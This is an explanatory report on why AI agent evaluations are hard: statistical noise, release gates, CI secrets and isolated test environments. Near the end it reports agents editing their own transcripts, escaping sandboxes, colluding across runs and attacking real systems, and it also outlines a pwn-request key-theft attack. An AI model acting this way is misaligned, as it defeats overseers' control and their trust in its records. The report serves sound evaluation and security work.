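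Infrastructure problems sometimes remove part of a test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. Faulty tasks are a different problem because they give the same wrong result every time, so repeating the evaluation doesn't correct the error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. Coding evaluations inform decisions under the company's safety policy.

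When an agent test fails, an engineer can't easily tell why. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that the failure may come from a real defect, an unlucky sample, something in the environment or a mixture of these, and that current test frameworks offer little help with replaying the run to find out.

### How much a pass rate can vary by chance

Statisticians describe the chance variation in a pass rate by its standard error:

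*standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)*

Here *p* is the true pass rate and *n* is the number of prompts. For a model that passes 95% of the time on a test of 100 prompts, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. If the gate requires a score of at least 93, chance alone will block this model about 13% of the time.

The formula treats every prompt as having the same 95% chance of passing. In a fixed set of prompts, some pass every time and some fail every time, and these add nothing to the variation between runs. If 95 prompts always passed and five always failed, the score would be 95 on every run. This is why the scores that Bjarnason and colleagues collected varied somewhat less than the formula predicts. For one agent that solved 34% of the 500 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across the ten runs was 1.5 points. The formula is still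 the right one when the prompts are a sample of everything users might ask and the team wants to estimate performance on the rest.

False alarms also add up across the tests in a gate, as in the earlier example of 50 required tests. If each test has the same 1% false-alarm rate, 20 independent tests block about 18% of sound changes, and 100 block about 63%. For a suite of 100 to block only one sound change in 20, each test would have to fail by chance less than once in about 1,900 runs, a far stricter standard than the 1% that OpenShift allows. In practice, failures tend to cluster because one slow server can disrupt many tests at once, so fewer changes are affected but more tests fail each time. Google's Gemini CLI project demotes unstable evaluations to address this problem.

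### The price of certainty

The alternative is to run enough prompts to tell a real change from chance. To compare an old version with pass rate *p₁* and a new one with *p₂*, a team needs about this many prompts for each:

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, counting apparent improvements as well as declines, and it should have 80% power, meaning that it catches a real change of the given size 80% of the time. For a fall from 95% to 93%, the formula gives about 2,200 prompts per version. Because the difference is squared, halving the change to be detected roughly quadruples the number of prompts.

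If a model fails on average once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is about *e*^(−*n*/10,000), which drops to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. More generally, after *n* runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If one failure turns up, the team needs about 47,000 runs in total to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

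The table prices these calculations at $10 a rollout, the average that AISI reported for its hacking tasks.

| What the team wants to establish | Total runs | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate has fallen from 95% to 85% | 280 | $2,800 |
| From 95% to 90% | 860 | $8,600 |
| From 95% to 93% | 4,400 | $44,000 |
| From 95% to 94% | 16,300 | $163,000 |
| Failure rate is below 1 in 100 | 300, all clean | $3,000 |
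| Failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000, all clean | $300,000 |

For short questions that cost a fraction of a cent, even the last row is affordable. For agents, a gate that catches a collapse costs little, so noise doesn't rule out gates in general, but catching a slight decline or a rare disaster costs a great deal. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, assuming typical variation, detecting a change of 10 points takes one run of the 500 tasks per version. Detecting 5 points takes two runs, 2 points takes nine, and 1 point takes 36.

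Imperfect judges make rare failures even harder to rule out. If a judge wrongly flags one safe transcript in 1,000, then 30,000 safe runs will produce about 30 false flags, and a person has to read each one before the team can call the result clean. If the judge also misses half of the real failures, the team needs 60,000 runs instead. The result applies only to prompts like those in the test, so 30,000 clean runs of one scenario provide very little evidence about a different one.

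When the rule is to release a new version unless it is significantly worse than the old one, small tests can let a worse version through. With 100 prompts per version, a fall in score from 95% to 93% would be statistically significant less than one time in ten. A developer who spends less on testing is therefore more likely to get a release approved.

### Making the runs repeatable

Fixing the random seed is the easiest response. It removes variation in how the software picks tokens, but it can't control rounding on a shared server. Larsen's results at temperature zero show how much variation can remain.

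Deterministic inference removes the rounding differences as well. Engineers at Thinking Machines rewrote the model's arithmetic to be batch-invariant, so that each sum runs in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers to the Feynman question were then identical. On a smaller model, the change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after the engineers improved one of the slower parts. A team needs control of the servers to do this, so the method suits a developer testing its own snapshots better than a start-up that buys access to a model.

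A repeatable result can still be misleading. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of ten on some prompt, freezing the random picks has a 90% chance of freezing a run in which it behaves. In that case the test passes every time, while users still encounter the failures. Determinism also helps least when a gate is used to assess a new version. A new snapshot, or even a reworded instruction, changes the probabilities and so the whole course of a rollout, which makes the new version's score in effect a fresh random sample. The gate at 93 would no longer fluctuate for an unchanged model, but it would still block some harmless changes by chance. Determinism is much more useful after a failure, because an engineer can replay exactly what happened.

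Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the evaluation measures. In one scaffold, a coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose zero for stability when testing for dangerous abilities could badly underestimate a model. Another model scored about the same at both settings, so the size of the error is hard to predict. Some projects go further and replay stored model responses, as the tests for Microsoft's VS Code editor do. This removes the model's variation completely, but it also prevents the tests from detecting changes in the model.

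### Repeats and paired comparisons

Averaging over more runs reduces noise slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Halving it takes four times as many runs. Even running the same 20 scenarios a hundred times, which measures a model's behavior on those scenarios precisely, leaves much uncertainty about its behavior on other scenarios.

A paired comparison can detect the same change with fewer prompts. The team gives the same prompts to the old and new versions and looks only at those where the results differ. Suppose 3% of all prompts pass on the old version and fail on the new one, while 1% do the reverse. The pass rate has fallen by 2 points, as in the earlier example, but the team now needs about 780 prompts instead of 2,200. It needs fewer because most prompts are easy or hard for both versions, so differences in difficulty between prompts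 add less noise. The benefit shrinks when the versions differ at random on many prompts, which is likely if a model gives different verdicts on the same request from one run to the next.

Pairing shows only whether a new version is worse than the last one, a limitation that matters more for safety than for product quality. If the pass rate falls by half a percentage point with each release, it will drop from 95% to 90% over ten releases, possibly without a significant difference in any of the ten comparisons. A developer can guard against this by also comparing every release with one fixed older version, as long as that version is still available.

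### Stopping early

A sequential test decides after every run whether to stop. AgentAssay uses one that the statistician Abraham Wald devised, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester names an acceptable pass rate and an unacceptable one, say 90% and 80%. Each result then adds to a running total the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at 80% than at 90%:

- A pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12.
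- A failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or about +0.69, which cancels roughly six passes.

If the tester accepts a 5% risk of blocking a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one, testing stops with a pass when the total reaches −2.25 and with a fail when it reaches +2.89. Twenty successful runs in a row are enough to pass, and five straight failures are enough to block. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 90% or 80% takes about 55 runs on average, roughly half as many as a fixed-length test would need. An agent between those rates, at around 85%, takes longer and may need well over 100 runs, so in practice a team has to set a maximum.

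When failures should be rare, this kind of test can block a release after very few failures but needs many clean runs to pass it. If a 99.9% success rate is acceptable and 99% is not, two failures within the first 190 runs are enough to block, while passing takes about 250 clean runs. The test also doesn't get around the rule of three, because when every run is clean, evidence builds up slowly however often the tester checks it.

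### Three-way verdicts and AgentAssay's savings

AgentAssay returns a third verdict, "inconclusive", when the runs don't give a clear answer. Bhardwaj computes a 95% confidence interval, the range of true pass rates that fit the data reasonably well. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. The interval is about 79% to 96% after 50 runs and 83% to 95% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end reaches 85.3% and the agent passes.

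When AgentAssay compares two versions, it also gives a pass only if the test had enough power to detect a decline of the size the team cares about. A test that is too small now produces an inconclusive result instead of the pass it would once have produced.

In a release pipeline, AgentAssay deploys on a pass, blocks on a fail and sends inconclusive results to a person. A noisy or underfunded evaluation therefore leads to a manual sign-off. This avoids overstating the evidence, but it works only if inconclusive results are rare enough for someone to review them properly. Bhardwaj suggests a maximum of 30 runs per scenario for routine use, which the paper estimates is enough to detect declines of 15 points or more. An agent whose safety had declined by 5 points would often be sent to the reviewer, as would many agents that had not changed.

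Bhardwaj tried the method on five models and three kinds of task, in 7,605 runs that cost $227. The sequential test cut the number of runs per check from 100 to 22 and the cost from about 29 cents to 6. But the conditions were very favorable. The agents in this comparison passed every run, so the test always stopped at the earliest point its settings allowed. An agent with even a few failures would need more runs. The tasks were also tiny, averaging between about 100 and 560 tokens depending on the model, whereas a realistic agent rollout often uses hundreds of thousands.

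More importantly, nobody had planted a fault for the method to find. Bhardwaj lists the detection power of pass/fail testing as zero, which means only that the pass rate never dropped. A second technique, which compares "fingerprints" of how an agent works (the tools it calls, the number of steps, the length of its output), scored 0.86. Without a known fault, it's hard to tell how many of its detections were real changes rather than false alarms. Bhardwaj was still preparing the experiments with deliberate faults.

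The paper's headline figure of 100% savings comes from analyzing stored transcripts instead of doing new runs. This can answer new questions about an old version, but as Bhardwaj acknowledges, it can't show whether a new version has got worse, which is what a release gate is meant to detect. AgentAssay is a sensible design for a gate on noisy evaluations. Its experiments show that it can stop testing early when nothing is wrong, but they don't establish how reliably it would catch an agent that had become less safe.

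### Retrying until the test passes

Many software teams rerun flaky tests and accept any pass. This is reasonable for ordinary code. If a network fault spoils 2% of runs, a test that gets three tries will fail by bad luck about eight times in a million. A real bug usually breaks the test on every try, so retrying removes false alarms and hides few bugs.

Retrying a failed test makes sense only when something outside the thing being tested caused the failure. If a model misbehaves on a prompt in one run out of ten, a failed run correctly shows what the model does. A release gate that runs the prompt once catches the misbehavior 10% of the time, while a gate that allows up to three tries and passes the model if any of them succeeds catches it once in 1,000. On a test with 20 such prompts, the first gate would block the model about 88% of the time and the second about 2%. Users get no retries,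 so one in ten who send such a prompt would still see the bad behavior.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much the two readings can differ. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. If solving a task stood for behaving safely, a gate that required at least one pass in five attempts would in effect use the 52.9% figure, even though the 15.5% figure is the relevant one for someone who relies on the agent five times in a row.

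Repeated attempts belong in safety testing, as long as one bad run counts against the model. If a model fails one run in ten on average, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The same rule works for dangerous abilities, where one successful attack is enough. But a limit of zero failures becomes harder to meet with every extra run, so a developer that tests more thoroughly will block its own releases more often. Setting a tolerated failure rate in advance avoids this problem, though a company may be uncomfortable writing down how often its model may misbehave.

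A team can still safely rerun a test if the machine crashed before the agent did anything, because that run contains no information about the agent. It is harder to decide whether the machine caused other failures. In Anthropic's memory example, the agent ran out of memory because of the tools it chose. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceeded the output limit, which are at least partly the model's doing. An agent that wiped the wrong directory could crash its own environment and leave only an infrastructure error. A team that reruns such cases automatically should keep the discarded transcripts and count them for each version, because a new model that crashes its environment twice as often as the old one has changed in a way that someone should investigate.

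## How access to keys and private data limits testing in open-source projects

Even a cheap evaluation with consistent results can go unrun because the CI server has no API key for the model. This happens mostly in open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change. Outside contributors can't write to the project's repository, so they change the code in their own copy, called a fork, and send a pull request. The API key for a paid model is a secret, and GitHub doesn't pass secrets to tests triggered by a pull request from a fork.

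### Why pull requests from forks get no secrets

Testing a change means running it. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that for an ordinary pull request, even the workflow file, which tells the server what to do, comes from the proposed version. Someone with no rights in the repository can therefore choose the commands that the project's server runs. If the server held the key, one added line of code could print it. GitHub blanks out any secret that appears in a log, but the code could instead send the key to another computer. So GitHub runs code from forks without secrets, and with a token that can read the repository but not change it.

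CircleCI, another CI service, has a setting that passes secrets to builds from forks. CircleCI's *Security advisory* recommends that most projects turn it off.

A missing key doesn't always produce a clear error. 2i2c's *TIL* describes how the organization lost time on tests for a tool that writes changelogs. The tests needed a token to avoid GitHub's limits on how often a program can request data. The maintainers had stored the token correctly, but the tests received an empty string because the pull request came from a fork. Reopening the pull request from a branch of the main repository fixed the problem, but only people with write access can do that.

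A project has to decide what a test should do when no key is available. If the test fails, every outside pull request fails with it, so the project can hardly require it. If the test skips itself, the job passes even though no model ran. Agenthooks, a library that lets other software watch and veto what a coding agent does, skips its tests. Its *e2e* (2026) describes end-to-end tests that run a real agent and check, among other things, that a denied tool call is really blocked. These tests spend real model tokens and need agents that someone has logged in to, so they run only on request and are "inert in CI". The check on denied tool calls is arguably a safety test, and it runs only if a developer remembers to start it.

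The code editor Zed has a workflow, *Agent Servers E2E Tests*, that uses a stored Anthropic key. It runs once a day and on pull requests that change certain agent code. A pull request from a fork would not get the key, so an outsider's change may not be tested with a real model until the daily run after it is merged.

Outsiders can run tests that require access keys on their own computers with their own keys, but then the maintainers have to take their word for the result.

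### How pull_request_target can expose the keys

GitHub does offer a trigger, `pull_request_target`, that supplies secrets when a pull request comes from a fork. Projects use it for jobs such as labeling new pull requests. By default, it runs only code from the project's default branch, the main version that maintainers have already accepted. This default is safe, but it makes the trigger useless for testing a change, because the tests would run on the old code.

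To test the new code, a developer has to tell the workflow to fetch it from the fork. An attack then takes four steps:

1. The attacker forks the repository and edits a file that the tests use, such as the Makefile, which lists the commands behind `make test`.
2. The attacker opens a pull request. GitHub starts the trusted workflow from the default branch and gives it the secrets.
3. The workflow downloads the attacker's version of the code. Nothing in it has run yet.
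4. The workflow runs `make test`. The server executes the attacker's commands, which can read the key and send it elsewhere.

The attacker doesn't need anyone to merge the change. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and it has caused several compromises. Datadog Security Labs' *The Case For Github Actions Security After Recent Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) cites the s1ngularity attack on Nx, a software build tool. It also describes hackerbot-claw, an AI-powered campaign that exploited other weaknesses in GitHub workflows and ran its own code in more than half of the repositories it targeted.

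Testing new code with a live model is dangerous because the test needs the code and the key at the same time. Changes to a prompt are a partial exception. GitHub's guidance allows a trusted workflow to read a fork's files as long as it treats them only as data, so the project's existing code could send an outsider's new prompt to the model without running any of the outsider's code. But if the model under test can use a command line, an outsider could write a prompt that tells it to read the key.

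GitHub has tightened the `pull_request_target` trigger in stages. The first change, announced in November 2025 and described in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, took effect on 8 December. The workflow file now always comes from the default branch. Before that, an attacker could open a pull request against an old branch whose workflow still had a vulnerability that the maintainers had fixed in the default branch. The change didn't stop a current workflow from fetching and running a fork's code.

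In June 2026 GitHub also released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard step for downloading code, which no longer fetches a fork's pull request in these privileged workflows. GitHub scheduled the same restriction for older supported versions on 16 July, though projects that had pinned an exact version had to upgrade manually. The restriction doesn't cover code that a workflow downloads with ordinary `git` commands, or workflows that start when someone posts a comment. That month GitHub (2026) also let organizations prohibit the trigger in all their repositories.

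GitHub then added a default policy that blocks `pull_request_target` in public repositories, and set enforcement for 2 December 2026 on affected projects that had relied on the default settings. Maintainers can still allow the trigger explicitly, and can switch off the download restriction with `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`. GitHub lists authenticated checks on a proposed change as a legitimate reason to do so. A project can therefore still run a model test this way, but only if a maintainer chooses to. Maintainers who never consider the question now get no model test on outside changes, whereas a few years ago they might have exposed a key.

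These limits don't affect pull requests from within the same repository, so a company that develops its model or product in private rarely faces them.

### Testing without handing over the key

Projects have several ways around the rule, and each gives up something different.

| Workaround | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer approves each run | The new code with the real model | Changes that no maintainer gets round to |
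| Run the test after the merge | The new code with the real model | The chance to stop the merge |
| Mock model | The code that handles a model's output | The model's behavior and the effect of the prompt |
| Small local model | The code and prompt with some working model | The behavior of the model that users get |
| Recorded responses | The new code with the real model's past answers | New requests and changes in the model |

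In the GitHub discussion *Feature Request*, blowfishpro asked for secrets to become available once a maintainer had approved an outside pull request, arguing that this would add no new risk. The reply restated the existing rule. Projects can arrange something similar, for instance by copying the outsider's branch into the main repository, but the reviewer then has to check for attempts to steal secrets as well as for bugs. That is hard because build commands, configuration files and dependencies can all run an attacker's code. The approval also has to apply to one exact version of the code, or the contributor could push a different one afterward.

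A project can limit the damage by restricting what its test key can do. 2i2c used a read-only token and kept the credential for publishing its software where the tests couldn't reach it. The equivalent for a paid model is a key with a low spending limit. But if the limit is $20 a day and each test run costs 50 cents, a prankster could use up the budget with 40 runs, and the check would then fail for everyone until the next day.

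A mock model is a small program that replaces a language model and returns prewritten replies. According to Microsoft's *Running Smoke Tests*, some of the tests that drive the whole VS Code editor use one. Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of evaluations, also uses one. In the earlier example, where a tool must refuse to open a password file, a mock is arguably better than a real model, because a well-behaved model might never try to open the file. But a mock gives the same reply to every prompt, so a developer could delete an agent's instruction not to touch other people's files and every test with a mock would still pass.

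A small open model can run on the CI server itself, so it needs no key, and unlike a mock, it responds to the prompt. It can show that a conversation runs from start to finish, but it is a poor guide to safety because it may refuse requests that the product's usual model accepts, or accept requests that the usual model refuses.

### Replaying recorded responses

Recorded responses preserve more of the real model's behavior. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* describes how cagent, a tool for running agents, uses them. During recording, cagent passes each request to the model provider and saves the request and reply in a file. During replay, it matches each new request against the file and returns the saved reply. Replayed tests give the same result every time, take milliseconds and incur no model fees.

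VS Code's newer agent tests also use recordings. As Microsoft's *Agent host end-to-end tests* explains, replay needs neither a token nor a network connection, so an outsider's change doesn't have to wait for a key. If the agent sends a request that isn't in the recording, the test fails. This is safer than skipping the test by default, because a change that nobody has tested against a model can't pass unnoticed. Making new recordings, however, requires a credential. VS Code's *Running Integration Tests* lists CI jobs for these tests on Linux, Windows and macOS.

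Some behavior, such as streaming a reply live or stopping an agent partway through its work, doesn't replay reliably, so the developers switch off those tests during replay. One of them, "can abort a running turn", runs only when someone is making recordings. Whether a user can stop an agent is close to a safety question, but this test can't run in the ordinary way on an outsider's pull request.

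A replayed test can also pass for the wrong reason. In August 2026 a VS Code developer added tests that save the full prompt the software assembles for each model, so that any later change shows up. According to the commit message, reproduced in Navigara's *Bhavya U* (2026), the first version passed even though it had saved a 12-character prompt and no tools for a whole family of models. The test code hadn't recognized the format of those models' requests and had treated the contents as empty. The developer then made the tests fail whenever the prompt or the tool list is empty.

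### How VS Code tests Copilot Chat

In June 2025, VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) announced that the code for Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant in the editor, was now public and invited pull requests. The team had anticipated the testing problem in a planning document, *Open-source AI functionality provided by the Copilot Chat extension*, in which kieferrm argues that open source is useful only if outsiders can take part in development, including running the AI tests.

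By then the tests relied heavily on stored model responses, which the team kept in a shared database. Under Microsoft's rules, giving the public even read-only access would have required the team to follow the procedures for a production service. The published code instead keeps the responses in the repository. Willison (2025), in *microsoft/vscode-copilot-chat*, calls this cache the project's "neatest trick", because it makes tests of an unpredictable model repeatable.

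According to a March 2026 copy of GitHub Copilot Chat's contributor guide, the simulation tests send prompts to real models, and each test runs 10 times because the answers vary. A baseline file records the results of all the runs. The answers are cached, and later runs reuse them as long as the prompt is the same. A pull request fails if the cache lacks an answer the tests need, but only VS Code team members may add answers. An outsider's pull request also fails if it includes new cache entries, and a team member then has to delete the entries and recreate them on their own machine.

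The guide doesn't explain this last rule. A likely reason is that an outsider could invent or edit an answer to make the test pass, and a reviewer couldn't easily tell.

Outsiders can finish testing a change by themselves when it is unlikely to affect what the model does, but they need an employee's help when it probably will. If an outsider fixes a bug in the code that inserts the model's suggestions into a file, the prompts stay the same, so the tests can run the new code on the stored answers without a key. If the outsider instead rewrites one sentence of an instruction that the assistant sends with every request, none of the stored answers match any more, and the pull request fails until an employee runs the model again.

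That may be a reasonable tradeoff. The pull request stays blocked while the evidence is missing, so the rule can delay a prompt change but prevents it from being merged untested. However, a worse score doesn't necessarily block a change. A pull request fails if its results differ from the baseline file, but the developer can add the new results to that file in the same pull request. The automatic check then becomes something like a manual sign-off, because a reviewer has to notice the lower score and object.

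Tests that use cached answers run the current code against old model output, so they can't detect whether the provider has updated the model since the recording. Recording ten answers instead of one makes it less likely that the cache contains only good behavior, but if a model misbehaves in one run out of ten, there is still a 35% chance that none of the ten recordings will show it.

The employees-only rule may have changed since March. The file path of Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code* shows that the company had moved the assistant's code into the main VS Code repository by April 2026. The instructions for the newer agent tests require a credential to make recordings but don't limit the job to employees. Outsiders probably still need the team's help, because a later version of the instructions, VS Code's *Agent host end-to-end tests*, requires every new such test to pass a build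 in the team's Azure pipeline before it is merged.

For changes that could alter the agent's behavior, the team also runs a live benchmark. Kasper (2026), in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, explains that adding a particular label to a pull request triggers Microsoft's servers to build the changed version, publish it as a test agent and run the benchmark on it. A link to the results then appears on the pull request. The team wants these results before it merges any change to a core tool or a system prompt. Kasper doesn't mention a score that blocks the merge automatically, so this too looks like a sign-off. The analysis stays in a private repository, so outside contributors can see that their change was benchmarked but not what the benchmark found.

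### Test data that outsiders can't download

An outsider may lack the data for a test as well as the key. The code that evaluates AI assistance in Chrome's DevTools, the browser's tools for inspecting web pages, is public. Chromium's *DevTools AI Evals Suite* explains that the suite evaluates stored outputs, which are in a Google storage bucket only Google employees can access. Evaluations that call a model also need a key for Gemini, Google's model. An outsider could get a Gemini key, but not the stored outputs. They could generate their own outputs, but their scores wouldn't be comparable with Google's.

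Private data and licenses limit what open-source projects can publish with their tests. Some of the Copilot Chat tests drew on private bug reports, so Microsoft planned to review every file before publication and omit the repository's history. blowfishpro writes open-source extensions for commercial software and would breach its license by publishing the libraries the tests need. VS Code's developers have to check each test recording for user names, access tokens and the names of unreleased models before they commit it.

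Gated datasets are a milder case. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, an owner can require users to log in and accept conditions before downloading. GAIA, the set of web-research questions in HAL's price list, works this way. A person can do this in a few minutes, but a CI server needs an access token. The token is a secret, so GitHub withholds it from pull requests sent from forks, and tests run on those pull requests can't load the questions.

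The main argument for keeping test items private is that models may be trained on published ones. A developer might do this on purpose, or the items might end up in web pages used as training data. Kasper notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could sometimes reproduce the official solutions from memory. In a safety test, a model that had learned the published prompts might refuse them all but comply with the same requests worded differently.

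Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from rerunning it or finding its mistakes. Errors like the broken tasks that OpenAI reported in SWE-Bench Pro could go unnoticed for much longer if only the owner can read the questions. Outside evaluators often have the opposite problem, since they may have good private tests but need a company to give them access to its model.

Some benchmarks publish only part of their data. GAIA released the answers to some of its questions and withheld the answers to 300 others. A project could do the same with a safety test, publishing part of it for contributors to run and using the private part after the merge, on servers that have the keys. A model that scores much better on the public part than on the private one has probably seen the public questions before, provided the two parts are equally hard. But if an outside contributor's change fails only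 on the private part, the maintainers can't show the contributor the question and still keep it private.

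## Why tests of AI agents need isolated environments

An outsider with an API key can run a question set on a laptop. An agent test also needs an environment for the agent to act in, and building it can take more work than writing the tasks. An agent with a command line can delete files, install software or contact other computers, so it's unwise to run one on a machine that holds anything valuable, even if the task looks harmless.

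### What an agent test needs

Each rollout should start on a fresh machine. In the earlier test, the agent must leave a forbidden file alone. If it deletes the file during the first rollout and the second rollout uses the same machine, the file is no longer there to misuse and the agent gets a clean score. A run of 1,000 rollouts needs 1,000 identical starting points, and the team has to wipe each machine afterward.

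The test machine needs the tools the task requires, and usually something for the agent to interact with, such as a server to break into or a second model playing a customer. Network rules determine which other computers the agent can reach.

The team also needs a log of everything the agent does, stored where the agent can't change it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI hacking evaluation in July 2026, agents worked hard to find ways to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way.

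### Containers, virtual machines and cyber ranges

Most agent tests run in containers. A container has its own files and programs but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer that hosts it. It starts in seconds and needs little memory of its own. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. An agent could escape a container through a flaw in the shared kernel. It would normally need a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to escape a virtual machine, and the hypervisor is usually harder to attack.

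A cyber range is a simulated company network, generally made of many virtual machines. Its isolation is no stronger than that of the individual machines, but it can represent much more than a single machine can.

| Environment | What it keeps separate | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Files and programs, but not the kernel | A Linux server, or a few on a simple network |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system | Any ordinary computer, including one running Windows |
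| Cyber range | A group of machines, with firewalls between them | A company network with staff accounts, defenses and dead ends |

The standard hacking test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent breaks into a server and retrieves a hidden string of text. It is easy to grade because the grader only has to compare two strings. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about AISI's own tests, most of these challenges consist of a handful of containers that can all connect to one another, so the agent hardly has to explore. They also rarely include Windows, which most companies use, or the monitoring that might detect an intruder.

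AISI runs virtual machines on its own powerful servers. It considered adding firewalls to containers, but decided that they would still lack Windows machines and realistic monitoring. It doesn't rent or buy a ready-made range because those on the market mostly train people or test older kinds of AI. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, and thinks that is probably the right use of their time.

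### Twenty-five gigabytes before the first task

Even a test that runs in containers can be too big for an ordinary release pipeline. For example, according to Inspect Evals' *MLE-bench*, the first run of that test takes about half an hour to build a container image, the template for each sandbox, and the image fills about 25 GB of disk. The data for all 75 data-science competitions in the test is about 3.3 TB and takes about two days to download and prepare. A "lite" version with 20 competitions still needs about 158 GB.

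A developer can build the image once on a workstation and reuse it for months. Hosted CI machines are typically small, and the service wipes them after each job, so a project would have to rebuild the image every time or store it elsewhere and download it. For the hypothetical team with 40 code changes a day, rebuilding alone would take 20 hours of machine time daily. Downloading 25 GB over a one-gigabit connection takes more than three minutes, which is tolerable if the machine has room for it. The full data set would take too long for a gate with OpenShift's four-hour limit.

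A project could keep its own server with the image and data already on it, but someone would have to maintain it. If the server also tests pull requests from strangers, their code could leave something behind that affects the next job.

Some of the setup can't be automated, because the data come from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, and a person has to join each competition and accept its rules. Kaggle no longer lets anyone accept the rules for two of the 75 competitions, so Inspect Evals leaves those out. By default it runs only one competition, which suits someone trying out the software, but a team that keeps the default will test very little.

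### A $168 run on a range that took months to build

The gap between the price of a run and the price of the environment is much wider for cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on AISI's hardest range so far, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no planted way in. The agent started outside the company's systems, without a login, and had to take control of the research department's Windows machines.

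OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In March, AISI had limited its smaller hacking tasks to 50 million tokens, which would have cut off at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs.

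At the median price, 12 runs cost about $2,000, less than a month's pay for a security engineer. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building the range. So the price of a run is almost no indication of whether an organization can afford a test like this. Once the range exists, testing another model on it is cheap but slow. Even the fastest run took a little over five hours, which would have exceeded OpenShift's time limit.

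The cost of building ranges also recurs, because models outgrow them quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended company, and a later version completed both of the ranges AISI then had. AISI expected the Zero Energy range to hold "for a lot longer" than it did, according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range still separates the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can now show how much further a model could go only by how fast the model finishes.

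A range also becomes outdated as new security updates are released. Zero Energy's machines had updates from before September 2026, while real companies keep installing new ones. Someone has to update the range, check that it still works, and decide whether results from before and after the update are comparable.

AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world, which AISI had meant to require. The result is still alarming because the models had to defeat the internal defenses, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not do, but it doesn't show that they could have broken in from the intended starting point.

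### When the walls failed in 2026

Dangerous-capability tests give an agent a reason to attack something, usually with the model's normal safeguards switched off. If the environment isn't fully isolated, the agent may attack a real system. This happened to several testers in 2026. The causes of these incidents varied, so no single fix would have prevented them all.

In OpenAI's July evaluation, agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sandbox that was supposed to be sealed. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

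The message board also made the success rate a poor estimate of what one agent can do. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest, and the group reached results that its members couldn't have reached alone. The usual formulas for standard errors don't apply here, because they assume that one rollout doesn't affect another.

Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in July and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems. The models did not have to break out of their test environments, because a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open. Irregular, an outside company that tests models for AI developers, had built the environments and meant them to have no connection. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. OpenAI's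 models attacked a real website in much the same way in another misconfigured Irregular test.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan marked 9.2 million of them for closer review, and Anthropic reported in September that it had found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs in all, so an environment with a gap in its isolation had mostly produced results that looked normal.

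AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring rather than monitoring of the test itself.

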